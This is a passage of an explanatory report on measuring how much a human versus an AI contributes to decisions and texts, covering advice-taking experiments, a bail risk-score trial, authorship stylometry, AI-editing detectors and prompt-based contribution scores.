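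Douer and Meyer say they focus on unique contribution mainly because their model is meant to help designers. Chockler and Halpern's formula is of limited use to designers because it applies to one known set of actions and one outcome. An operator who follows every alert only passes it on, and the factory would get the same results if it connected the sensor directly to the flushing system. Douer and Meyer also worry about fairness. An organisation can satisfy a demand for human involvement by adding someone who approves whatever the machine recommends, and that person may be blamed, or blame themselves, for errors they couldn't reasonably have prevented.

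This is a convincing reason to calculate the score before creating such a job, but a weaker reason to excuse the officer afterwards. If an officer's expected share is close to 0, the bank should not tell customers that the officer's review makes much difference to who gets a loan. But a low score afterwards may mean either that the officer had no useful information to add, as at the dairy, or that the officer had it and didn't bother to use it. Unlike a score based only on past decisions, the dairy calculation can distinguish these cases because it starts from what a rational operator should do.

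The record may also contain no case where the officer's authority mattered. Suppose one officer would refuse if the AI suddenly began recommending enormous loans to people with no income, and another would sign anything. Until the AI makes such a recommendation, both score 0. If it makes one in 10,000 files and the first officer stops the loan, that officer's share rises to about 0.15%. Overruling the AI once on a trivial loan would raise the share by the same amount, because entropy doesn't depend on how much money was at stake.

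## What do experiments show when the AI's advice is changed or withheld?

Experiments that change what officers see can distinguish an officer whom the AI persuaded from one who reached the same verdicts independently, which agreement rates and entropy scores cannot do. An officer cannot decide the same file for the first time both with and without a recommendation, but researchers can approximate that comparison in three ways.

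| What the researcher does | What this can show | What stays unknown about one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a judgement, shows the advice, then asks again | How far the person moved after seeing the advice | Whether a second look alone would have moved them |
| Shows the advice on randomly chosen cases and withholds it on the rest | The average effect of having the advice | What the person would have decided in the other condition |
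| Randomly varies what the advice recommends | The average effect of one recommendation compared with another | What the person would have decided after a different recommendation |

Randomisation makes the groups of cases alike on average, so a difference in decisions too large to be chance must come from the advice. But withholding advice and varying it measure different effects. An officer might read a file more carefully whenever a recommendation appears, whatever its content. If the bank withheld recommendations at random, the AI's measured effect would include this extra care, but it would not if the bank varied them instead.

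Varying the advice in real decisions can harm people, because decision-makers would be falsely advised to deny some applicants. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that separates the effect of the content of an algorithm's input to decisions from the effect of having any such input. The experiment was designed so that no applicant would be worse off than without it.

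### Judging first, then seeing the advice

When the decision is a number, researchers who record it before and after the advice often report the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an officer would lend 100,000 yuan, the AI recommends 60,000, and the officer settles on 70,000. The weight is (70,000 − 100,000) / (60,000 − 100,000), or 0.75, because the officer moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's figure. The weight would be 0 if the officer ignored the advice, 1 if the officer adopted it, and −0.25 if the officer reacted by raising the loan to 110,000. Campagner and colleagues give a version with absolute values, which would change the −0.25 to +0.25 and hide that the officer moved away from the advice.

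The formula measures how much of a disagreement the person gave up, so 0.75 is not the AI's share of the loan decision. Suppose another officer starts at 61,000 yuan and ends at the AI's recommended 60,000. That officer's weight of advice is 1, higher than that of the officer who moved by 30,000, although the advice changed the loan by only 1,000 yuan.

If the officer's first figure was already 60,000 and didn't change, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so researchers have to leave such files out of the average.

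For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can use the switch fraction, which is the proportion of initial disagreements in which the person ends up adopting the AI's answer. Suppose an officer first disagrees with the AI on 20 of 100 applications and then adopts its verdict on 5 of them. The switch fraction is 5/20, or 25%. (Campagner and colleagues also use the name for switches divided by all recommendations, which here would be 5%.)

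The 25% excludes the other 80 files, but the AI may have affected those too. An officer who was about to call an applicant's supplier might skip the call after seeing that the AI agreed. Neither measure detects this, because the officer's decision stays the same. Campagner and colleagues count a change in confidence as influence, so a bank could detect some of these effects by asking officers how sure they were before and after seeing the advice.

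Both measures can also overstate the AI's effect, because people sometimes change their minds when they look at a file again. A control group that reconsiders its decisions without any advice would show how often this happens.

A harder problem is that asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice changes the job. If a researcher made officers at the Zhejiang lender decide first, the officers could no longer use the recommendation to choose their questions for the applicant. They might also be reluctant to change an answer they had already written down. The experiment would then measure how officers use a recommendation after making a decision, but the bank wanted to know how they use one that they see beforehand.

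### Relying on the AI in the right cases

A switch fraction also doesn't distinguish an officer who switches when the AI is right from one who switches when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own, and leaves reliance undefined when the two answers agree.

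They then compare the person with two imaginary decision-makers. The first always makes the best choice possible with the available information. The second follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but in the cases where doing so helps most. The gap between these two is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second decision-maker and the real person is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

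Suppose the AI is right about 12 of the 20 disputed loan applications and the officer is right about the other 8, and that the files contain enough information to show which of them is right about each one.

| Officer | Files on which the officer follows the AI | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses perfectly | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
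| Follows it the right number of times, but is right to do so on only 7 files | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last officer relies on the AI exactly as much as the perfect one and still does worse than the officer who follows it blindly. (Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the most that a perfect chooser could gain over always following whichever of the two is better, which here is 8 decisions.)

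One of the three earlier experiments reanalysed this way was Lai and Tan's, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even someone who always chose perfectly between its judgement and a person's would have done little better than the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from combining the two. Telling people how accurate the AI was helped them more than highlighting the words it had relied on, mainly because they got better at choosing when to follow the AI.

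In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of about their own ability. Together they did better than either alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

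In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's immediately. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, how much people relied on the AI was closer to the right amount when they judged first, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. This suggests that asking for a first judgement can change the reliance that a researcher is trying to measure. The comparison is uncertain, though, because people who saw the AI's prediction immediately gave no first judgement, so researchers have to borrow or estimate one for them.

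The perfect chooser's performance is also hard to estimate. Every hotel review is different, so a computer given the right answers can find a rule that fits these reviews better than any rule would fit new ones. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they used a cruder method that groups similar cases.

### What each party knew

A person may often follow the AI because they have little to add or because they don't use what they know. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the ideal decision-maker described earlier. On the chest X-rays, each of the five AI models held at least 20% of the total available value that the radiologists' reports had missed.

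The deepfake figures reported earlier (65% of the available value for the AI's predictions and 15% for people's unaided answers) come from an experiment in which 5,524 people judged videos, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their answers. The AI made more use of flickering faces than people did, while people made more use of whether someone in the video had dark skin. After people saw the AI's predictions, their answers captured about as much of the information in such clues as before. Guo and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI's predictions without working through the information in them.

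The researchers value each party's decisions separately, so the 65% and 15% are not shares of a total. If a person and the AI notice the same flicker, both get full credit for it.

In a third dataset, on re-arrest predictions, Guo and colleagues found that a fact can change an AI's prediction a lot without making it much more useful. For one defendant, having a single prior charge lowered the predicted risk by about 0.14, ranking second among the facts affecting the prediction. It added only marginally to the prediction's value to a human decision-maker, by about 0.007 on a different scale.

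Campagner and colleagues combine many of these measures. They sort yes-or-no decisions into eight patterns by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. They applied their measures to more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. Final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the AI's influence was much more modest. Their influence index is based on inter-rater reliability, which measures how consistently two judges agree. It equals the reliability between the final decisions and the AI's, minus the reliability between the first decisions and the AI's. The highest value was 0.27, for X-rays.

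When a clinician's answer about an MRI scan was wrong and the AI's was right, the odds that the clinician kept the wrong answer were almost seven times the odds that they switched to the right one. These clinicians kept control of their decisions but made mistakes that the AI could have prevented.

The index improves on agreement because it subtracts the agreement that was already there. But an index of 0.27 doesn't mean that the AI decided 27% of the cases. If the AI moved a clinician towards its answer on some scans and away from it on others, those effects would partly cancel out in the index.

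### A trial of risk scores in court

Most of these studies took place outside the participants' normal work. The best evidence from real decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a person must deposit money (cash bail) to be released before trial or only sign a promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

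A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, on which they were based. The judge could ignore the recommendation. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

The interim data cover 1,891 cases, one for each person arrested. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the AI's recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

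| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended against it | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. It hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, because the judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. Someone looking only at the overall bail rate would have concluded that the scores had no influence.

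The judge agreed with the recommendation three-quarters of the time when the printout was provided, and almost as often (69.9%) without seeing it. An auditor who saw only the cases with a printout might mistake that agreement for deference.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, from cases between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. Decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the scores were available and 58% when they weren't. But providing the scores had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or new criminal activity. In the group with scores, 28% of all people were linked to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group.

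Griffin and colleagues' best guesses at the reason are that the scores didn't predict behaviour well and that bail itself may make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would commit a crime or miss a court date without cash bail but not with it. If the second explanation is right, the judge's share of the decision doesn't measure the judge's share of the result. The scores and the judge together determined whether someone had to pay, but in about 95% of cases that decision didn't affect whether the person would commit a crime or miss a court date.

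It is hard to tell whether the scores made decisions more accurate, because nobody can see how a person who had to pay cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation helps because both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would behave well without cash bail. If the judge releases more of these people without cash bail when the scores are available, the judge must be imposing it unnecessarily on fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy when the judge had the scores, and found that following the formula automatically would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

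They also had a large language model decide the cases, and it did worse than the judge. The model was from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The judge didn't see its answers, so the test doesn't measure how a language model's advice would have changed the judge's decisions.

### What "showing the advice" included

The 5.6 points are the effect of everything that came with the printout. The printout contained a summary of the person's criminal history, which might have changed some decisions even without a score. The prosecution and defence lawyers could see the scores too, according to Griffin and colleagues, so some of the effect may have come through their arguments.

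The same judge decided cases with and without a printout, and may have learned from the printouts which people the formula rates as risky. This would raise the judge's agreement with the formula in the cases without a printout and make the measured effect too small. The analysis assumes that earlier cases didn't affect later ones in this way, and Ben-Michael and colleagues limited it to first arrests to make that more plausible.

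Effects can also fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that suddenly introduced risk scores. Releases without a financial condition rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. The study compared cases just before and just after the scores were introduced, which is a reasonable substitute for a randomised trial if nothing else changed at the same time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports Stevenson and Doleac's finding that risk scores in Virginia affected sentences, but that judges used them less over time and were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial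 and sentencing decisions.

### From the average to one defendant

Dane County can use the average effect to decide whether the scores are worth using, or to predict roughly how many decisions would match the recommendations if every hearing had them. It could also reject a claim that its judge simply followed the formula. These conclusions depend on the judge, the formula and the mix of cases staying much the same.

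The trial varied the printout but always kept the judge. The printout raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 points compared with the judge alone. To measure the difference the judge made, we have to compare the judge's decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the formula automatically. With the printout available, the judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases, and so changed that share of decisions compared with the formula alone. The two figures have different baselines and need not add up to 100%, so the county couldn't conclude that the formula determined 5.6% of the decisions and the judge the other 94.4%.

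The printout may also have changed more than 5.6% of decisions, because that figure is a net effect. If it never switched a decision away from the recommendation, it changed about 6% of decisions. But the agreement rates would be the same if it had switched 30% of decisions toward the recommendation and another 24.5% away from it, which is more than half of all decisions.

When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 51.6% of cases with a printout and 43.3% of similar cases without one. If we assume that a recommendation of cash bail never makes the judge less likely to impose it, the printout made the difference in about one in six of the cases where the judge saw it and imposed cash bail (8.3 of every 51.6). Without that assumption, the proportion could be anywhere from one in six to all of them. The assumption is untestable, and is the same kind that gave the single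 answer of 71% for the loan officer earlier.

Even if the one-in-six figure is correct, it is the probability that the printout changed this defendant's bail, not the formula's share of the decision. Without the printout, the judge either would still have imposed cash bail on this person or would not have, and a defendant who appeals wants to know which.

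## How much of a finished text can be credited to the human?

A judge or loan officer chooses between a few options, so researchers can count how often advice changes the choice. But a grant proposal contains thousands of choices about wording and content, and the funder usually sees only the finished text. Long before AI could write, scholars were trying to identify authors from the text alone, and some of the newer methods build on theirs.

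### Recognising an author by habit

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing habits. Its most famous case is the *Federalist* papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787–88 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the dispute by counting words.

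Hamilton and Madison wrote very similarly. Their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words, so sentence length couldn't distinguish them. Words such as "war" didn't help either, because their frequency depends on the topic. Mosteller and Wallace got their best results from function words such as "by", "to" and "upon", which a writer tends to use at a steady rate whatever the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

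Mosteller and Wallace illustrate their method with the word "also". If Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, the probability that it appears four times in a 2,000-word paper is 0.16% if Hamilton wrote the paper and 1.5% if Madison did. Four uses therefore favour Madison by about 10 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace combined ratios like this for 30 words, and the results favoured Madison for all 12 disputed papers. After adjustments for weaknesses in the method, the odds for the least certain paper were 80 to 1.

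Hamilton and Madison wrote three other papers jointly, so the question for these is how much each man contributed. For No. 18, the unadjusted odds were about 60,000 to 1 for Madison. These odds compare the hypothesis that Madison wrote the whole paper with the hypothesis that Hamilton did. Neither is true of a joint paper, and the odds don't measure what share of it Madison wrote. Mosteller and Wallace say only that Madison seems to have written "the lion's share" of Nos. 18 and 19. They leave No. 20 open, partly because Madison may have borrowed much of it from Sir William Temple.

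An invented example shows how much the odds of authorship can differ from the share a person wrote. Suppose every 100 words double the odds in favour of whoever wrote them, and Madison wrote 60% of a joint paper with Hamilton. If the paper has 2,000 words, 12 blocks of 100 words favour Madison and 8 favour Hamilton, so the odds for Madison double four times on balance, to 16 to 1. If the paper has 10,000 words, they double 20 times, to about a million to 1, although Madison's share is still 60%.

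Editing makes credit harder to assign. Rudman (2012) argues that many of the 12 disputed Federalist papers, perhaps all, were collaborations, and criticises Mosteller and Wallace for ignoring how much Hamilton and Madison edited each other. Mosteller and Wallace had considered whether Madison might have heavily revised Hamilton's drafts, but thought it unlikely because matching Madison's word rates would have taken enormous revisions. Small edits can still mislead, as when Hamilton added a "whilst" to No. 51 while preparing a later edition. The word was typical of Madison, so the edit slightly strengthened the evidence that Madison wrote the paper.

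Songs that John Lennon and Paul McCartney published under both names raise the same problem. Glickman, Brown and Song (2019), in *(A) Data in the Life*, trained a model on 70 Beatles songs and parts of songs known to be by one man, using features such as chords and melodic steps. It identified the right composer 76% of the time. For "In My Life", it gave McCartney a 19% probability of having written the verse and 44% for the bridge. Glickman and colleagues suggest that the bridge may be close to 50% because both men worked on it, as Lennon recalled. But a probability near 50% can also mean that the model couldn't distinguish the two men's writing, and this estimate was very uncertain. The model also gave McCartney a probability close to 100% of having written "The Word", which the two men wrote together and which Lennon described as mostly his. Glickman and colleagues warn that the model's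 predictions may be less trustworthy for collaborations, because it was trained only on music with a single author.

### Finding the AI's part

AI-generated text also has a recognizable style. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human and AI texts on 14 simple features. In most tests, these features distinguished the two with more than 90% accuracy, although accuracy fell to 79% for one of the eight AI models. The AI texts had a more varied vocabulary and a more even distribution of words.

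AI editing changes human text in different ways than full AI generation does, so where an edited text falls between human and AI-generated writing may not indicate the AI's share. Shan and colleagues had three models edit human texts, producing 273,420 versions. Vocabulary became slightly more varied, but words became less evenly spread. The largest change was in lexical density, roughly the proportion of words that carry content, a measure that helps little in recognising fully AI-generated text. A detector trained on fully AI-generated text may therefore not measure AI editing well.

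A mixed text may also have no separate human and AI parts to find. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two cases in *EditLens*. If an applicant writes the background section of a proposal and an AI writes the methods, each word has one author and a detector can look for the boundary. If the applicant writes a paragraph and the AI paraphrases it, there is no boundary, because the ideas are the applicant's and the words are the AI's throughout.

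Thai and colleagues estimate how much an AI has changed a text. They took reviews, stories, news articles and other human writing from before the release of large language models in 2022, and had three AI models edit it following instructions that ranged from correcting mistakes to rewriting. They measured how far each edited version was from its original in two ways, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts' meaning and by counting how many phrases in the edited version had a close match in the original. They then trained a language model on 60,000 texts to predict this distance when given only the final text.

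The resulting detector sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the best competing detector. Its combined score for the three categories, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, which it had not been trained on, and to 0.85 on text from an unfamiliar AI model. The models in these tests are from 2025 or earlier, so the detector's accuracy may differ on text from current models.

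Validating the score as a measure of quantity is harder. Thai and colleagues showed three people 100 pairs of edited texts and asked which version in each pair contained more AI editing. Agreement among the three people and the distance measures was about 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detector was also less reliable when a person had edited the AI's writing. Experts' edits should have lowered the score, but in 11% of documents they did not.

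A single score also doesn't show where the editing happened. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates for each word whether an AI changed it and by how much. The overall score is the proportion of words affected multiplied by the average size of the change, so very different edits can have the same score, as in this invented example.

| | Words affected | Average size of change | Overall score |
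|---|---|---|---|
| Light corrections throughout | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| One rewritten passage | 15% | 0.8 | 0.12 |

Given one word that an AI had edited and one that it hadn't, the detector ranked the edited word higher 88.5% of the time. It also distinguished AI editing from ordinary revision. When people revised their own essays, the average score stayed at 0.011, while AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. Like the previous detector, it did worse on AI text that people had edited. The score fell after editing in 97% of documents in one dataset but only 67% in another. Bao and colleagues say the detector should not be the sole basis for judging authorship or misconduct.

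### Why the amount of editing is not the AI's share

Subtracting an editing score from 100% does not reliably give the human's share of a text. Thai and colleagues say explicitly that they aim to predict the size of the change, not to attribute authorship, and in several cases the size of the change does not match how much the human contributed.

Deleting text can change a proposal greatly but barely affect its phrase-matching score. If an AI cuts seven of an applicant's ten aims and leaves the other three unchanged, every remaining phrase matches the original, so the measure detects no editing. Bao and colleagues' word labels also leave out deletions, because a deleted word isn't in the final text to be labeled.

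The opposite can happen with a summary. Thai and colleagues tested nine of the standard edits in the writing assistant Grammarly, and "Summarize this" was among the highest-scoring, although a faithful summary contains only the author's ideas.

A small edit can also matter more than a large one. Suppose an AI changes "adults" to "children" in a 500-word project summary. Under Bao and colleagues' definition, one word can add at most 0.002 to the overall score. But the applicant would now need different participants and a different ethics review, and might be applying to the wrong funder.

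Some of these problems might be less serious if detectors identified a text's creator and its editor separately. *Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, proposes a detector with four categories that does this. It is meant to distinguish human writing polished by an AI from AI writing altered to look human, two cases that a funder might want to treat very differently.

Even then, a text that an AI wrote from a prompt would count as the AI's creation whatever the prompt contained. One applicant may have typed only a title, and another may have supplied three pages of aims, methods and preliminary results. To tell these cases apart, we need to look at the prompt as well as the text.

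### What the prompt accounts for

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a person's contribution to a text by how much more predictable the text becomes once we know what the person told the AI.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. The less probable a token is, the more information it carries. A token with a probability of 1/8 carries log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit. Adding up the bits for every token gives the text's self-information. If x is the human's input and y is the finished text, then:

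human contribution = [I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y)

I(y) is the self-information of the text y when the model has no prompt, and I(y|x) is its self-information given the human's prompt x. Suppose that for a paragraph of a proposal, I(y) is 300 bits and I(y|x) is 120 bits. The prompt accounts for 180 of the 300 bits, so the human's contribution is 60%.

This measure gives the AI credit for whatever the human's prompt doesn't explain, including randomness, whereas Douer and Meyer's entropy measure gives the human credit for whatever the AI's output doesn't explain. When Xie and colleagues made the model's word choice more random by raising its temperature setting, the human's score generally fell, even though the person's input was the same.

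Unlike entropy, self-information can be calculated for a single text, so the measure can be used after the text is written. Its baseline is the same model writing without a prompt. The result can be negative if the prompt makes the text less likely.

### Testing the measure

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, scientific paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. They then gave AI models different amounts of information about each item. The models either polished the full original or wrote a new text from a summary, the title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The scores fell in that order, with polishing highest.

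This is a reasonable first check, but only a very poor measure would fail it. The news articles averaged 533 words, while their summaries averaged 78 and their titles 9. A polished version of an article is easier to predict from a prompt that contains the whole article than from one that contains only its title. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries and most of the subjects that were treated as human input, so the test varied how much information the prompt contained, not how much work or thought a person had put into it.

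Xie and colleagues also compared the measure with people's judgements. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of prompts and texts and decided which in each pair had the larger human contribution. The majority agreed with the measure on 95.93% of the pairs.

However, the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, to avoid ambiguous comparisons. The 95.93% therefore doesn't cover closer pairs, which a funder is most likely to argue over. Most of the 61 disagreements were on pairs that differed by less than 0.2, so agreement would probably have been lower if the closer pairs had been included.

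The comparison also tests only the order of the scores. If we squared every score, 60% would become 36% and 90% would become 81%, but the order would stay the same, so the annotators would agree with the new scores just as often. Their judgements therefore support the claim that the prompt determined more of one text than of another, but they can't show that the human determined three-fifths of a text that scores 60%.

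### What can change the percentage

The score depends on both the person's input and the model that calculates the probabilities. These invented figures show how the 60% could change.

| Situation | Bits without the prompt | Bits with the prompt | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 300 | 120 | 60% |
| A model that knows the field better scores the same text | 200 | 110 | 45% |
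| The same prompt produces twice as much text | 600 | 400 | 33% |
| The applicant pastes in an AI-written draft and asks for polishing | 300 | 15 | 95% |

The choice of scoring model matters in practice because companies often don't release their models' probabilities. Xie and colleagues used two openly available models, Llama-3 and Mixtral, to score text from four commercial ones. In every combination, human contribution ranked highest when the AI polished a person's text and lowest when the person supplied only a subject, with the same order in between. This is good evidence for using a substitute model to rank texts, but a rule requiring a human contribution of at least 50% would also have to specify the scoring model.

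The score is designed to fall as a text gets longer, because the person's input becomes a smaller part of the total information. Xie and colleagues found this, as expected, in texts of different lengths written from the same title. An applicant could therefore raise the percentage by asking for a shorter proposal.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. The formula counts everything in the prompt as the human's, whoever wrote it. In one real conversation that Xie and colleagues scored, a user pasted in a story and asked ChatGPT to retell it in the second person, and the human contribution was 93%. The score would have been the same if the user had copied the story from someone else. In another, a user asked for a 50-word description of an animal that was half elephant and half mouse. The human contribution was 16%, even though that user had at least thought of the animal.

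The formula also credits an honest applicant with any aim that the AI suggested and the applicant restated in a later prompt. Xie and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a person could get a model to produce almost any text by asking the model to repeat it, which would make the human contribution nearly 100%. They also caution that the information a person supplies is not the same as creativity or originality.

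### Trying to game the score

Xie and colleagues tested whether they could raise the score artificially by adding "Always choose words you rarely use" to some prompts and "Mimic human writing" to others. Neither instruction had much effect. Unusual words make a text less predictable both with and without the prompt, so the ratio changes little.

These are both short style instructions, but an applicant might instead add a lot of irrelevant material to the prompt. If the model ignored the material completely, the text would be as probable as before and the score wouldn't change. If the material confused the model, the score could fall. But material that seems irrelevant to the applicant's own ideas may still help predict the text. An applicant who pasted in 20 published proposals, for example, would make the field's standard phrases easier to predict and get credit for them. The two tests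 don't cover this, so a funder would need to test long prompts before relying on the score.

### Estimating a minimum without the prompt

Funders rarely have the prompt, so Xie and colleagues also estimate a minimum human contribution from the finished text alone. They reason that a text should be fairly predictable given the prompt that led to it. They therefore set a limit on how many bits of uncertainty per token could plausibly remain once the prompt is known.

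Suppose the limit is 0.8 bits per token and the 300-bit paragraph has 200 tokens. At most 160 bits could then remain, so the prompt must have supplied at least 140, and the minimum human contribution is 140/300, or 47%. If the paragraph were so conventional that it had only 150 bits, the estimate would be slightly negative. Xie and colleagues take a negative result to mean that the text could have been written with little or no human contribution.

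This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same 1,500 pairs. It also distinguished human from AI-generated text well on four sets of test data. But it doesn't identify why a text is improbable under the model. An applicant who writes conventional prose without AI help could get a lower minimum than one whose AI produces odd wording because of a high temperature.

The estimated minimum can also be too high, because Xie and colleagues set the limit one standard deviation above the average for a sample of real prompts, and some real texts will exceed it. If the paragraph had 100 tokens instead of 200, the limit would be 80 bits and the estimated minimum 73%. But the actual prompt left 120 bits unexplained, so the measure that uses the prompt would still give 60%. A funder who treated 73% as a guaranteed minimum would overstate the applicant's contribution.

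### Choosing among drafts

None of these methods credits a person for choosing well. Suppose the AI writes eight drafts of a proposal from one prompt, and the applicant reads them all and submits the best. Choosing one of eight equally likely options supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a more predictable choice supplies less. Xie and colleagues' formula leaves these bits out because it counts only the prompt as human input. Including them in the earlier example would raise the human's input from 180 to 183 bits, and the contribution only from 60% to 61%.

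Yet the choice of draft may decide whether the proposal is funded. Suppose seven of the drafts have a 10% chance of funding and one has an 80% chance. An applicant who submits a draft at random has about a 19% chance. One who recognises the best draft has an 80% chance, so the choice adds about 61 percentage points.

The two results differ so much because information measures how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how much better the chosen one is. Even choosing one draft from a million would supply only about 20 bits. Similarly, the loan officer supplies at most 1 bit by approving or refusing a loan. If an AI wrote a 2,000-word credit report to accompany the decision, the officer's share of the information would be close to zero, even if the AI had recommended refusal and the bank made the loan only because the officer approved it.

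We could instead credit the applicant with the improvement in the chance of success, but the size of that improvement again depends on the baseline. The 61 points are relative to choosing at random. If another AI could have ranked the drafts and picked one with a 70% chance on average, the applicant's judgement added only 10 points. If all eight drafts were about equally good, the applicant's judgement added almost nothing, however carefully they read them. Part of the improvement is also a joint effect, since the applicant could pick a good draft only because the AI had written one.

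Xie and colleagues advise caution in using their measure for copyright, because selecting, editing and compiling an AI's output may involve significant creative work. An applicant may also do such work by rejecting a whole approach and starting again, or by deleting five of the eight aims that the AI proposed. The finished proposal doesn't show these rejected drafts and aims, so reviewers would need a record of how the applicant worked to give any credit for rejecting them.

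## Can a record of the work show who set the goals and who did the thinking?

A work log, such as the chat history behind a proposal, records how the applicant worked. It can also consist of keystrokes, edits or screenshots. Its simplest use is to show who typed what.

### Who typed the text

*The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), an early paper on this idea, describes a writing tool that stores every prompt and highlights the text the AI influenced. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) shows the history on the finished text by drawing masking tape over passages the AI wrote, eraser crumbs where the writer prompted the AI, and traces of glue where the writer discarded an AI suggestion. A teacher can see, for example, that a student generated several full drafts and discarded them.

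The software counts text as human-written if it can match the text to keystrokes. It counts everything else as AI-generated, including text pasted from another application. An applicant who retypes an AI's paragraph therefore gets credit for it, and one who pastes in their own notes gets none.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the marks on 70 people who regularly write for work. They all read a 600-word essay written with ChatGPT and answered seven questions about the essay and how it came about. Half saw the marks, and the other half saw the essay with the AI's sentences highlighted, next to the chat log. Readers with the marks got an average of 4.29 questions right, compared with 2.86 for readers with the log. On one question, 18 of the 35 readers with the marks were right, compared with 1 of the 35 with the log. Yet readers with the log felt almost as well informed. When asked whether they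 had enough information to assess the writing process, they gave 5.24 out of 7, and readers with the marks gave 5.74.

The study used only one essay, and some of the questions were about the kind of information the marks show. Still, it suggests that a funder who asks for the chat log may learn less from it than they think.

Siddiqui and colleagues also interviewed academic reviewers, who mostly didn't mind AI help with the writing. "I care about AI in the idea phase," one said. A keystroke record can't show who came up with an idea, because an applicant may type one that the AI suggested a minute earlier.

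### Who set the requirements

Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, software that looks for this kind of influence. It measures goal shaping, which means introducing or changing requirements for the finished work rather than fulfilling them. It runs in four stages, mostly using language models.

1. A model identifies what the conversation should produce, such as a travel plan, and splits each message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. It labels each action as shaping, executing or neither.
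2. A model lists the requirements. Each must be something a reader could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". The model also records who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. A model scores how much the actions in related messages influenced each requirement. Direct influence, such as stating the requirement, scores 4 or 5. Indirect influence, such as supplying a draft that makes the other party want a change, scores 1 to 3.
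4. The software adds up the scores for each party, keeping shaping and executing apart.

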